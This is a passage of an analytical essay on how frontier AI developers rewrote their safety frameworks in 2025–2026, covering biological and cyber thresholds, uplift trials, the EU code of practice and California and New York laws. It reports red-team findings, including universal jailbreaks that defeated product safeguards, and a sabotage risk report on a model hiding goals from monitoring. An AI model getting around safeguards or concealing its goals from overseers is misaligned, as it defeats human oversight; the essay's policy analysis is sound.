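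Two weeks later, on 1 August, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning at once. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, but that the company had not yet determined whether it had reached the CCL itself. The company based its assessment mainly on the model's general capabilities and on the opinions of 15 experts, eight of them from inside the company. The experts worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with its help. Their estimates of an attacker's chances without the model varied, but they judged that it gave substantial uplift at some stages compared with web searches. Google DeepMind added safeguards, wrote a safety case, and had its Responsibility and Safety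 Council review the case before launch.

All three companies acted because they could not show that their models were still below the threshold as written. None said that its model had crossed it. This approach is cautious because stronger protections arrive earlier than the text requires, but it also makes the trigger harder to check. An outsider with access to a model could try to test whether it can help a novice, but cannot test how confident the company should have been.

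### What OpenAI had to argue next

After rating ChatGPT agent as High, OpenAI needed to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The published summary of that argument illustrates how much a release decision involves once a developer can no longer settle it with a capability test.

OpenAI expected a would-be attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questioning. It trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and to give only general answers about research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Two automated filters check every conversation. The first flags biology content, and caught 96% of it in testing. The second, a reasoning model, classifies answers as dangerous or safe, and caught 84% of the dangerous examples in a deliberately difficult set. Staff can ban users who look for dangerous material and report extreme cases to the police.

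Several groups attacked these defences before launch. Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 179 sets of conversations, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI says that in each case it either fixed the problem or judged the content permissible. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal jailbreaks, or methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing. It found the product more resistant than comparable models but warned that the system's heavy reliance on monitoring could become a single point of failure.

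Finding and patching seven jailbreaks made the product safer, but it also suggests that others may exist. OpenAI accepted that somebody might discover a new one after release. It considered the remaining risk low enough because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people looking for them might lose their accounts, and the company expected to learn of any that became public and fix them quickly.

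OpenAI also tested whether the safeguarded product would help novices. People without a background in biosafety took one-hour quizzes on producing anthrax and abrin, a plant toxin, with and without ChatGPT agent. The average score on abrin was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it, and on anthrax it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI cited the trial as evidence that users could not piece together dangerous knowledge from individually harmless answers. But it had designed the trial to detect only a large effect, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. And because the safeguards were running, the scores reflect residual risk and are weak evidence of what the model could do if someone got around them.

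### Cybersecurity and AI research

Google DeepMind reported the earliest warning in cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a predecessor of Deep Think, reached the alert threshold for models that could greatly reduce the cost of major cyberattacks, and the company responded with safeguards and more frequent testing. Deep Think also reached the alert threshold, but Google DeepMind concluded that it was below the CCL because it still struggled with the challenges closest to real attacks and solved only 3 of 13 in the hardest set of one test suite. OpenAI placed ChatGPT agent below its High threshold for cybersecurity in July 2025, but by August 2026 it had placed its newest models above that threshold.

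In February 2026 Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated all the company's current cybersecurity tests, meaning that its scores were too high for the tests to measure further progress. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the challenges in one public set when allowed 30 attempts at each. Anthropic promised harder tests and closer monitoring, but its policy did not prescribe any response because it had no cybersecurity threshold.

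For AI research, Anthropic had chosen test scores below which it could safely say that a model had not reached the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 roughly matched those scores, so the company relied mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tools, but some thought it might with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's work on long tasks. In one automated test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance.

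METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of Anthropic's wider Risk Report, observed that the company's conclusion about risk depended primarily on this survey, because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but wrote that "the system for that has broken down". The sixteen employees surveyed are a small sample and have a stake in the answer, but they are among the few people who know what the job involves, and there was no obviously better source.

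Anthropic had partly anticipated this difficulty when it released the previous model, Opus 4.5. It promised then to write a report on sabotage risk for every more capable model, "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 considered the model's likely goals, its ability to hide them, and the company's monitoring and security. It put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". Unlike the 2025 pilot, which was an exercise, this report helped Anthropic comply with its policy even if its staff were wrong about whether the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic could no longer measure the capability trigger well, so it had in effect begun using a risk judgment as a backup.

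The company was also less sure than it wanted to be that Opus 4.6 was below the next CBRN threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. It said it had a limited understanding of the people who might attempt an attack and of how a model's capabilities would translate into real-world danger. It said this was partly because it lacked access to restricted information, which more capability testing would not provide.

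### What the uplift trials measured

Developers set biological thresholds to mark the point where a model makes a catastrophe substantially more likely. The most direct way to check whether a model has reached that point is an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. Anthropic ran one for Claude Opus 4 before its release. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger trial that included the same model, and the two trials give quite different impressions.

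| | Anthropic | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Groups of 8–10 outside contractors | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience |
| Time | Up to two days | Eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours |
| Task | Write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Carry out five laboratory tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence |
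| Help from AI | Claude with its safeguards removed | Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers |
| Comparison group | Basic internet resources | The internet, with AI tools blocked |
| Main result | Average score of 63% with Opus 4 and 25% without | 5.2% completed the three core tasks with AI and 6.6% without |

Anthropic's result was an uplift of 2.53 times. The company had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. The size of the trial justifies that caution, because each average carried a margin of 13 percentage points. At the extremes of those margins, the uplift could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times, a range that includes both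 thresholds. Every participant also made at least one critical error, so even the better plans would have failed as written.

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI and hid the assignments from the staff who assessed the results. Only four people with AI and five without succeeded, so the main result is weak evidence that AI gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They estimated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

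Other measurements suggested a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis.

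The trials measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Anthropic's trial graded participants on what they wrote, and language models are good at writing plans. In the laboratory, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices struggled to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Before the laboratory trial began, Anthropic had acknowledged that written exercises are much weaker proxies for real attacks, and that it did not know how much of a barrier practical skill would be.

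The laboratory result is more relevant to real attacks, but it does not show that Anthropic was wrong to activate ASL-3. It came nine months after the decision, and a benefit of up to 2.6 times remained plausible. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures to estimate the worst case, since models and their users will improve. The study also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

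Even a perfect uplift trial would leave most of the risk unknown. In the formula from the invented example, it would give the chance that an attempt succeeds once the attacker gets past the safeguards, but developers would still need to know how often people try and how often the safeguards fail. Two companies could agree that a model had crossed a threshold and on how much uplift it provides, yet their estimates of the danger of releasing it could still differ a hundredfold.

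### How far the crossings explain the rewriting

OpenAI's case best supports this explanation. OpenAI rewrote its framework three months before its first High rating, but it already expected to need one soon, and the timing of that expectation matters more than the timing of the rating. The changes also fit the explanation, because they focused on the safeguards OpenAI expected to need for more capable models and replaced a second capability score that would have been a poor guide to whether those safeguards worked.

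OpenAI gave four reasons for the revision and listed the need for stronger safeguards first. The others were more frequent releases, more competing developers, and the experience that it and other companies had gained. A company that sells AI can benefit from announcing that its models will soon "do new science", so the first reason would deserve limited weight on its own. OpenAI's decision in July to apply the costly safeguards makes that reason more credible.

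Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision came seven weeks after Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold, and its new acceptance criteria apply to models that have reached a CCL. The timing and the text are consistent with the explanation that models reaching the triggers prompted the change. But the company had already extended safety cases to every misuse CCL in February, before it released Deep Think, so the general approach predates the biological warning. Models reaching the triggers also does not explain why Google DeepMind added expected harm to its threshold definitions. It had been unable to say whether Deep Think met the old definition, and a definition that requires an estimate of harm is no easier to apply.

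Anthropic fits this explanation least well. It was the first of the three developers to act on a biological threshold, in May 2025, but it kept its structure of triggers for another nine months. If reaching a threshold were enough to make a developer rewrite its rules, Anthropic should have done so first. Part of the reason it didn't is probably that its old rules were still workable. Its ASL-3 standard already required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, so its staff could examine the safeguards without changing the policy. OpenAI's 2023 rule had no comparable test.

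Meta is a different kind of counterexample because it published its outcome-based framework in February 2025, months before any of these biological determinations. Meta may have foreseen similar problems, but a developer evidently did not need a model at the threshold to choose such a framework.

The explanation becomes more convincing for Anthropic in February 2026, when the company could not tell whether Opus 4.6 had reached its AI research threshold. A developer can switch on the protections it promised when a model has clearly crossed a threshold, but the trigger is no guide when the developer cannot tell whether the model has reached it. Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 by 10 February and replaced its policy two weeks later, although it also gave other reasons for the new version.

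## The EU code of practice and the California and New York laws

When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, safety frameworks were no longer purely voluntary. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act had required makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most advanced capabilities. Since 1 January 2026, California had required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. If these laws explain why companies rewrote their frameworks in 2025, the new versions should resemble what lawmakers asked for, and companies subject to the laws should have changed their frameworks more than others did.

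### The EU code's test for acceptable risk

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the code of practice of July 2025, which companies can follow to meet the AI Act's general duties. Its safety chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk, though the experts wrote the chapter with only 5 to 15 companies in mind.

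Before putting such a model on the EU market, a company that signs the chapter must follow a fixed sequence of steps, starting with identifying risks. Every signatory must consider four: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other risks and write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm.

The company next analyses each risk, which includes testing the model. Measure 3.4 also requires it to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, so a capability score alone does not satisfy the code. The estimates can be qualitative. The code gives the example of "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high", so two companies could both comply while meaning different things by "unlikely".

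Under Measure 4.1, the company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each compulsory risk, it must define systemic risk tiers, which are the levels it uses to judge acceptability. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", though the company may add other elements, such as estimates of risk or of how a model tends to behave. The company must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so that it does not run out of thresholds as its models improve. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge acceptability and why that method works.

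The decision must include a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. In the invented example, Model A's safeguards let 2% of attempts through, which gives 0.02 expected attacks a year against a limit of 0.05. If attackers found a jailbreak that raised the 2% to 10%, the figure would be 100 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1, twice the limit. A developer that wanted to allow for such a jailbreak would have to improve the safeguards before release, even though the model passes on current figures. The code does not set the size of the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate".

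Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before continuing. That can mean restricting the model, withdrawing it or adding safeguards, and then assessing the risks again.

The company makes this judgment itself but must justify it to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing such models. By the time the model goes on sale, the company has to give the office a report that explains in detail why it accepts the risks and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For its most capable models, it normally has to update the report at least every six months. The AI Office receives the report with almost no redactions, while the public gets a summary only where publication is necessary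 to assess or reduce the risk. Officials can therefore check the reasoning behind a release much better than they could when frameworks were voluntary, but outside researchers may see little more than before.

The code keeps capability tiers and follows them with a decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 1.1 preserves the basic form of a trigger, since a framework must describe which safeguards the company would need once a model reaches each tier. Future of Life Institute summarises Measure 4.1 as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", but the measurable part of the code is the capability tier, and no signatory has to state what probability of disaster it would accept. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, has the same two-part structure.

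The code thus adds a risk judgment to capability thresholds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made broadly the same change in 2025, which is consistent with legal influence. But this resemblance is weak evidence, because models reaching the biological thresholds would have pushed developers in the same direction.

### Signatories and deadlines

Signing the code was voluntary. MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported on 22 July that Anthropic would sign and that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had already committed to do so. METR's comparison of frontier AI laws (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it, so it has to show by other adequate means that it complies.

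The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The AI Act also allows it to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

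Developers therefore did all of the 2025 rewriting before EU regulators could punish a company for a poor framework. The law may still have influenced them, since companies usually prepare for a law before regulators can enforce it, but any legal pressure in 2025 came from the expectation of later enforcement.

### Could the drafts have shaped the early revisions?

Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI all published new documents before the final code, but they could have read its drafts, which appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The experts who led the drafting revised the text several times after comments from companies, civil society and independent specialists. The draft that Pistillo quoted in January 2025 already contained the central idea of risk tiers, so that idea was available to all four companies before they published.

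The companies could have taken the idea from the EU's early drafts or from the commitments many of them had made in Seoul in May 2024, because the wording is very similar. In Seoul, they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The Seoul commitments are more likely to have influenced the timing, because the February documents appeared around the Paris summit, which was the deadline. Google DeepMind's February changes also built on its own first framework.

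OpenAI revised its framework five weeks after the March draft, so the draft could have influenced it, but the text offers little evidence that it did. The framework's main terms, such as the Safeguards Report and the test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, do not come from the code, and OpenAI acknowledged that its reports parallel Anthropic's policy. None of the four reasons OpenAI gave for the revision concerned regulation, though this is weak evidence because a company may have reasons not to disclose legal advice. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracked, while the code's drafters kept manipulation on their list and later made it one of the four compulsory risks. OpenAI is unlikely to have made that change if it was rewriting its framework mainly to match the draft.

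### Shared phrases in Google DeepMind's September framework

The evidence is much stronger for version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published ten weeks after the final code. Some of its sentences are close to copies of sentences in the code.

| Subject | EU code, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of safeguards | "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | "our mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" |
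| Later gains in ability | "capability improvements after the time of assessment" | "capability improvements after the risk assessment" |
| When to assess a model again | When something has "materially undermined" the "justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" | When something may have "materially undermined" the "justification for why the risks stemming from the model are acceptable" |
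| When to review the framework early | On "reasonable grounds to believe" that its adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, is "materially undermined" | The same, in nearly the same words |

Two companies writing independently would be unlikely to choose the same three verbs in the same order, or to pair adequacy with adherence and then use the same phrase for the loss of both, though both might write that a safeguard could be "circumvented". The first two rows are especially strong evidence because both phrases come from the code's account of the safety margin. Google DeepMind's February list of factors for a safety case already included the likelihood and consequences of misuse, and in September the company added the other two directly after it.

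Google DeepMind's framework also matches the code's structure. It now divides assessment into identification, analysis and "acceptance determination", the subjects of the code's second, third and fourth commitments. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers the framework covers, while describing its research on the subject as "nascent". The section on updates uses the EU's legal term, "systemic risk", although the framework uses "severe risk" elsewhere.

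The code may also help explain why Google DeepMind wrote expected harm into its thresholds, which the biological test results could not. Measure 3.4 requires companies to estimate probability and severity, the two parts of expected harm, and Measure 4.1 allows them to include risk estimates in their tiers. This match is looser than the matches in wording, because the code permits such thresholds but does not require them.

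Other parts of the September text cannot have come from the code. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security for a dangerous model if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the model's weights outweigh the risks. (The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model.) The code's acceptance test does not mention benefits. Google DeepMind may also treat its security as adequate if that security matches what others apply to similar models. The code's version of this rule is narrower and exempts a company from securing a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

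The influence may have run in both directions. Companies commented on the drafts, so Google could have proposed some of the wording that it later adopted. The idea of a safety framework certainly came from industry. Anthropic wrote that the frameworks required by the code "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy", which is plausible, though it flatters the company. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched companies' existing practices to the code's safety measures, which was useful only because the two overlapped. Lawmakers took the framework and its capability thresholds from the companies, and at least one company then took the language of acceptable risk from the lawmakers.

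### Companies that signed, and one that did not

The record does not fit the idea that the code drove the rewriting. If it had, the companies that signed it should have changed their frameworks and Meta, which did not sign, should not have.

Meta did not sign the code, and it published its outcome-based framework five months before the final text came out. At the time, that framework looked more like a risk judgment than any signatory's did. Meta is an imperfect test of whether developers would have adopted this approach without the code, because the AI Act binds it regardless and it could read the drafts. But it was less exposed to the code than the signatories were, and it had no duty to follow the code's method.

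OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, accepting a duty to proceed only if risks were acceptable, but for months after it appeared they did not revise the public frameworks that governed their releases. When Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared company policies with Measures 4.2 and 8.1 that November, OpenAI's current framework dated from April and Anthropic's from May. The companies may have sent the AI Office a more detailed version. Under the code, a company must give the regulator its full framework but does not always have to publish even a summary.

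xAI fits the legal explanation better. It published its finished framework 18 days after the EU duties began, and called its two pass marks "risk acceptance criteria", which is the code's term without the word "systemic". The pass marks are measurable, as the code requires of tiers, but they are not based on capabilities. xAI appears to have adopted the required vocabulary without all of the required content.

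The EU code therefore probably explains much of the wording that Google DeepMind and xAI published in August and September, but it explains little of what Meta and OpenAI did earlier in the year. Anthropic signed the code in the summer but kept its capability triggers until the following February.

### What California and New York require

Unlike the EU code, California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, contains no test of acceptable risk. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the law's main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it.

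The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects. One of them is:

> thresholds used by the large frontier developer to identify and assess

whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The company must then explain how it applies safeguards on the basis of those assessments, and how it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards when deciding on a release. Other subjects include security, outside evaluation, internal governance and the risks of using a model inside the company.

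This is close to the structure of the early frameworks, in which a company set a capability threshold, tested the model and applied safeguards. The resemblance is unsurprising, because METR had found in August 2024 that every company policy it studied used capability thresholds, and California's legislators described voluntary frameworks as an existing "industry best practice". Nothing in SB 53 gives developers a reason to abandon these thresholds. A company could meet the requirements on thresholds and safeguards with a framework built entirely on triggers, provided it also explained how it reviewed the safeguards before a release, so developers have a fairly good reason to keep using capability thresholds.

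California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Both figures are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The law excludes risks from information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad kind of AI model that the law covers. A company therefore cannot exclude a risk on the grounds that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer. On this point the law is stricter than the version of marginal risk that counts other companies' models in the baseline.

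New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and then, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment that replaced most of the text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the amended act as the final version. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's wording on capability thresholds, but it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" them. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

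| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | Measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities" | Thresholds for capabilities "that could pose a catastrophic risk" | Same wording as California |
| Condition for release | The company finds the risk acceptable, with a safety margin | None stated; the company describes how it reviews risks and safeguards | None stated; the company gives the same description in detail |
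| Who sees the framework | The AI Office in full; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public, with permitted redactions | The public, with permitted redactions |
| Maximum penalty for breaking one's own framework | No separate penalty; fines under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

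Both American laws became less demanding on their way through the legislature. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks changes to the California bill, an earlier version required a protocol that described testing procedures "in specific detail". Legislators replaced this with a framework describing how the company "approaches" the subjects it covers. They also dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the text Hochul approved required less of developers, after pressure from the technology industry. The commentary *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that lawmakers could pass something only by working with the industry's existing approach.

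Illinois has since revived the audits. METR reports that the state's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether a company followed the required procedures, including its own framework, but not whether its models are safe.

### Why an enforceable promise may be a vaguer one

Before these laws, a company that broke its own safety framework mainly risked its reputation. In California it now also risks a fine, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The law protects employees who report a violation, so the company cannot count on hiding it.

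This gives developers an incentive to promise judgments instead of measurable limits, which lawmakers presumably did not want. Suppose a developer can promise either to stop training if a model scores above 50% on a named test, or to take "appropriate measures" if it considers the risk too high. The attorney general could prove a breach of the first promise from a single test result. To prove a breach of the second, the state would have to show that the company's own experts had judged the measures inadequate, or that no reasonable person could have thought them appropriate. The second promise is therefore safer for the company, and it may satisfy SB 53 just as well, because the law requires a company to address the listed subjects but does not say how strict its thresholds must be.

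The duty to explain changes also encourages companies to write flexible frameworks. A company that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This benefits the public by making it harder to weaken a promise quietly, but a company that expects to change its mind can avoid having to justify a revision by writing a flexible framework at the start.

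Some features of these rules reduce the incentive for vague wording. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the main duties cover, so the penalty alone may not lead lawyers to insist on vagueness. New York requires detail, which should limit evasive descriptions. The EU code is stricter still, because signatories must define measurable tiers and justify them to the AI Office. A vague framework could itself breach the code, whereas in California it mostly makes a breach harder to prove.

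What the companies wrote in 2025 gives the theory of looser promises only modest support:

- Google DeepMind removed two figures from its thresholds in September, along with its sentence about possibly putting development on hold. These changes appeared in the same revision as the phrases from the EU code, so the company's preparation for the law and its retreat from specifics coincided. The code's preference for measurable tiers makes it an odd reason to delete numbers, though fear of being held to them would explain it.
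- OpenAI gave up its limit on what a safeguarded model could do in April, more than five months before Newsom signed SB 53. It could have foreseen from the EU drafts that frameworks would acquire legal weight, but nothing in its account of the change suggests this was the motive.
- xAI moved both ways. It set two numerical pass marks after signing the EU code, but loosened the link between test results and safeguards.

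None of the companies has admitted writing looser promises because of the law, and none could be expected to. The strongest evidence that enforceability affected their choices came later, when two of them decided which of their promises the law would cover.

### Separate documents for legal compliance

SB 53 requires a company to comply with its frontier AI framework, but the company decides which document that is. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published a new document for this purpose, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would follow the California law. Anthropic wrote that the new framework would serve for SB 53 and other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and reflect what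 the company considered best practice, even where this went beyond the law or differed from it.

OpenAI made a similar division on 28 May 2026. Its new document serves as the framework required in California and as the public summary of the one required under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

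OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, shows what the law added to the company's existing rules. It uses the terms systemic risk, residual risk and safety margins, and in it OpenAI promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which a judgment of acceptable risk "may no longer hold". These all have direct counterparts in the EU code. OpenAI also uses the legal definition of harm, with its threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, restores manipulation as a risk category, and has its legal department oversee updates.

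Much of OpenAI's compliance document restates existing practice in the regulators' terms. OpenAI sets three tiers for biological and chemical weapons, and the second is the High threshold from April 2025, renamed. As an example of a safety margin, OpenAI cites its practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out. It had already done this with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, before the EU duties began.

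For the four compulsory risks, the EU code does not let a company replace capability tiers with other criteria. OpenAI's public document sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, which is one of the four. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The full version that goes to the AI Office may include tiers. If it does not, the AI Office will have to decide whether a risk judgment without a capability tier is good enough.

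A company can reasonably argue for keeping two documents. The legal definitions depend on computing power and on amounts of damage that may not match what a company worries about most. A company might also be reluctant to experiment with ambitious promises if each became a legal liability. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it writes that its Preparedness Framework is meant partly to advance the science of managing severe risks.

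The arrangement also leaves the companies' best-known promises largely outside the law. If Anthropic broke a commitment that appeared only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the fine for a company that breaches its own framework would probably not apply. In December 2025 Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments. It rewrote the policy two months later, publicly and with reasons, but the legal duty to justify changes probably did not cover that document. The policy may still fall under SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The ban applies wherever such statements appear, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company that changed its plans and announced the change would be hard to prosecute under that rule.

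The separate compliance documents are also some evidence that the law was not the main reason Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their original frameworks. Both companies could use the law's vocabulary in a compliance document without changing their own policies, and they would have had less need for a second document if they had rewritten those policies mainly because of the law. This argument is stronger for Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which came after its compliance framework, than for OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite, which came before the rules were final.

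Google DeepMind kept its legal and voluntary commitments in a single framework, while Anthropic and OpenAI separated theirs. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers the version of 17 April 2026, which sets out five steps: identify the risk, assess inherent risk, apply safeguards, assess residual risk, and decide whether to accept it. The company also added capability thresholds below its CCLs, for harm that is "significant" but not yet "severe". The commentary describes the split at Anthropic and OpenAI as unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's choice. If the single framework satisfies regulators in both places, the law did not force the other two companies to separate their commitments.

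## Criticism from risk-management researchers

Nuclear and aviation regulators had used the language of acceptable risk for decades before it appeared in both Google DeepMind's framework and the EU code. Researchers who knew that tradition began urging AI developers to adopt it about a month after Anthropic published the first safety framework. If their criticism explains why developers rewrote their frameworks in 2025, the new versions should contain what the researchers asked for, including the parts that no law required.

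### An early complaint about undefined risk

On 25 October 2023 Siméon Campos, posting as simeon_c, published *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. Campos had spent about ten months working on AI standards with specialists in medical devices and cars. The post compared METR's guidance and Anthropic's policy with ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management. Under such standards, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. It then looks for ways harm could arise, estimates how likely and how severe each is, and adds protections until the estimates fall within its limit.

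Campos's main objection was that companies had not first stated how much risk they would accept in their new policies. Anthropic had written, for example, that a model at the ASL-3 level was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the outside world. Campos pointed out that it matters a great deal whether "unlikely" means one chance in ten, a hundred or a thousand, and doubted that Anthropic's staff could show it was below one in a thousand. METR had suggested a threshold at which a model would let most people with a life sciences degree match specialists with doctorates at developing a biological weapon. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only a tenth of them could. Without a stated limit on risk, neither a company nor its critics can answer that question.

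Campos also objected that companies tested only for dangers they had already thought of, although the worst nuclear accidents had surprised engineers. Another objection was that METR's guidance let a company keep scaling up a dangerous system if it feared that less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and argued that it left the commitments with no force, since every company believes it is one of the good ones.

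Campos wanted companies to call their policies "voluntary safety commitments" and to say openly that they could not show these were sufficient. Campos also wanted an independent panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI specialists to estimate the danger of an ASL-3 model and publish its methods and results. The panel would start with questions such as how likely China or Russia was to steal the model in a given year. Campos had already asked some forecasters and safety researchers informally, and reported estimates above 1%, and as high as 5%, for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. These estimates came from Campos's own circle, and they are hard to check against events, because even a 5% yearly risk would leave a 93% chance of no catastrophe in 18 months, roughly the time since Anthropic first activated ASL-3.

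One commenter replied that supporters of the policies also considered them insufficient, and that the real disagreement was over whether enacting them would make stricter regulation easier later. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* similarly argued that even preliminary policies made protective measures more urgent and a pause more likely, but could not replace regulation. Both replies concern the policies' political effects, and neither answers Campos's question of what level of risk a given capability threshold represents.

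### Limits stated as likelihood and severity

In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues made the complaint more precise by arguing that companies should set risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might promise that releasing a model will add no more than a set number of percentage points to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage.

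Limits on risk have the advantage of using the same units for different dangers. A company that sets its biological and cyber thresholds separately may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. They leave the company free to find cheaper or better safeguards, so regulators need not write today's methods into law. They also tie the risk estimate to a decision, which makes it harder for a company to ignore a worrying estimate it commissioned.

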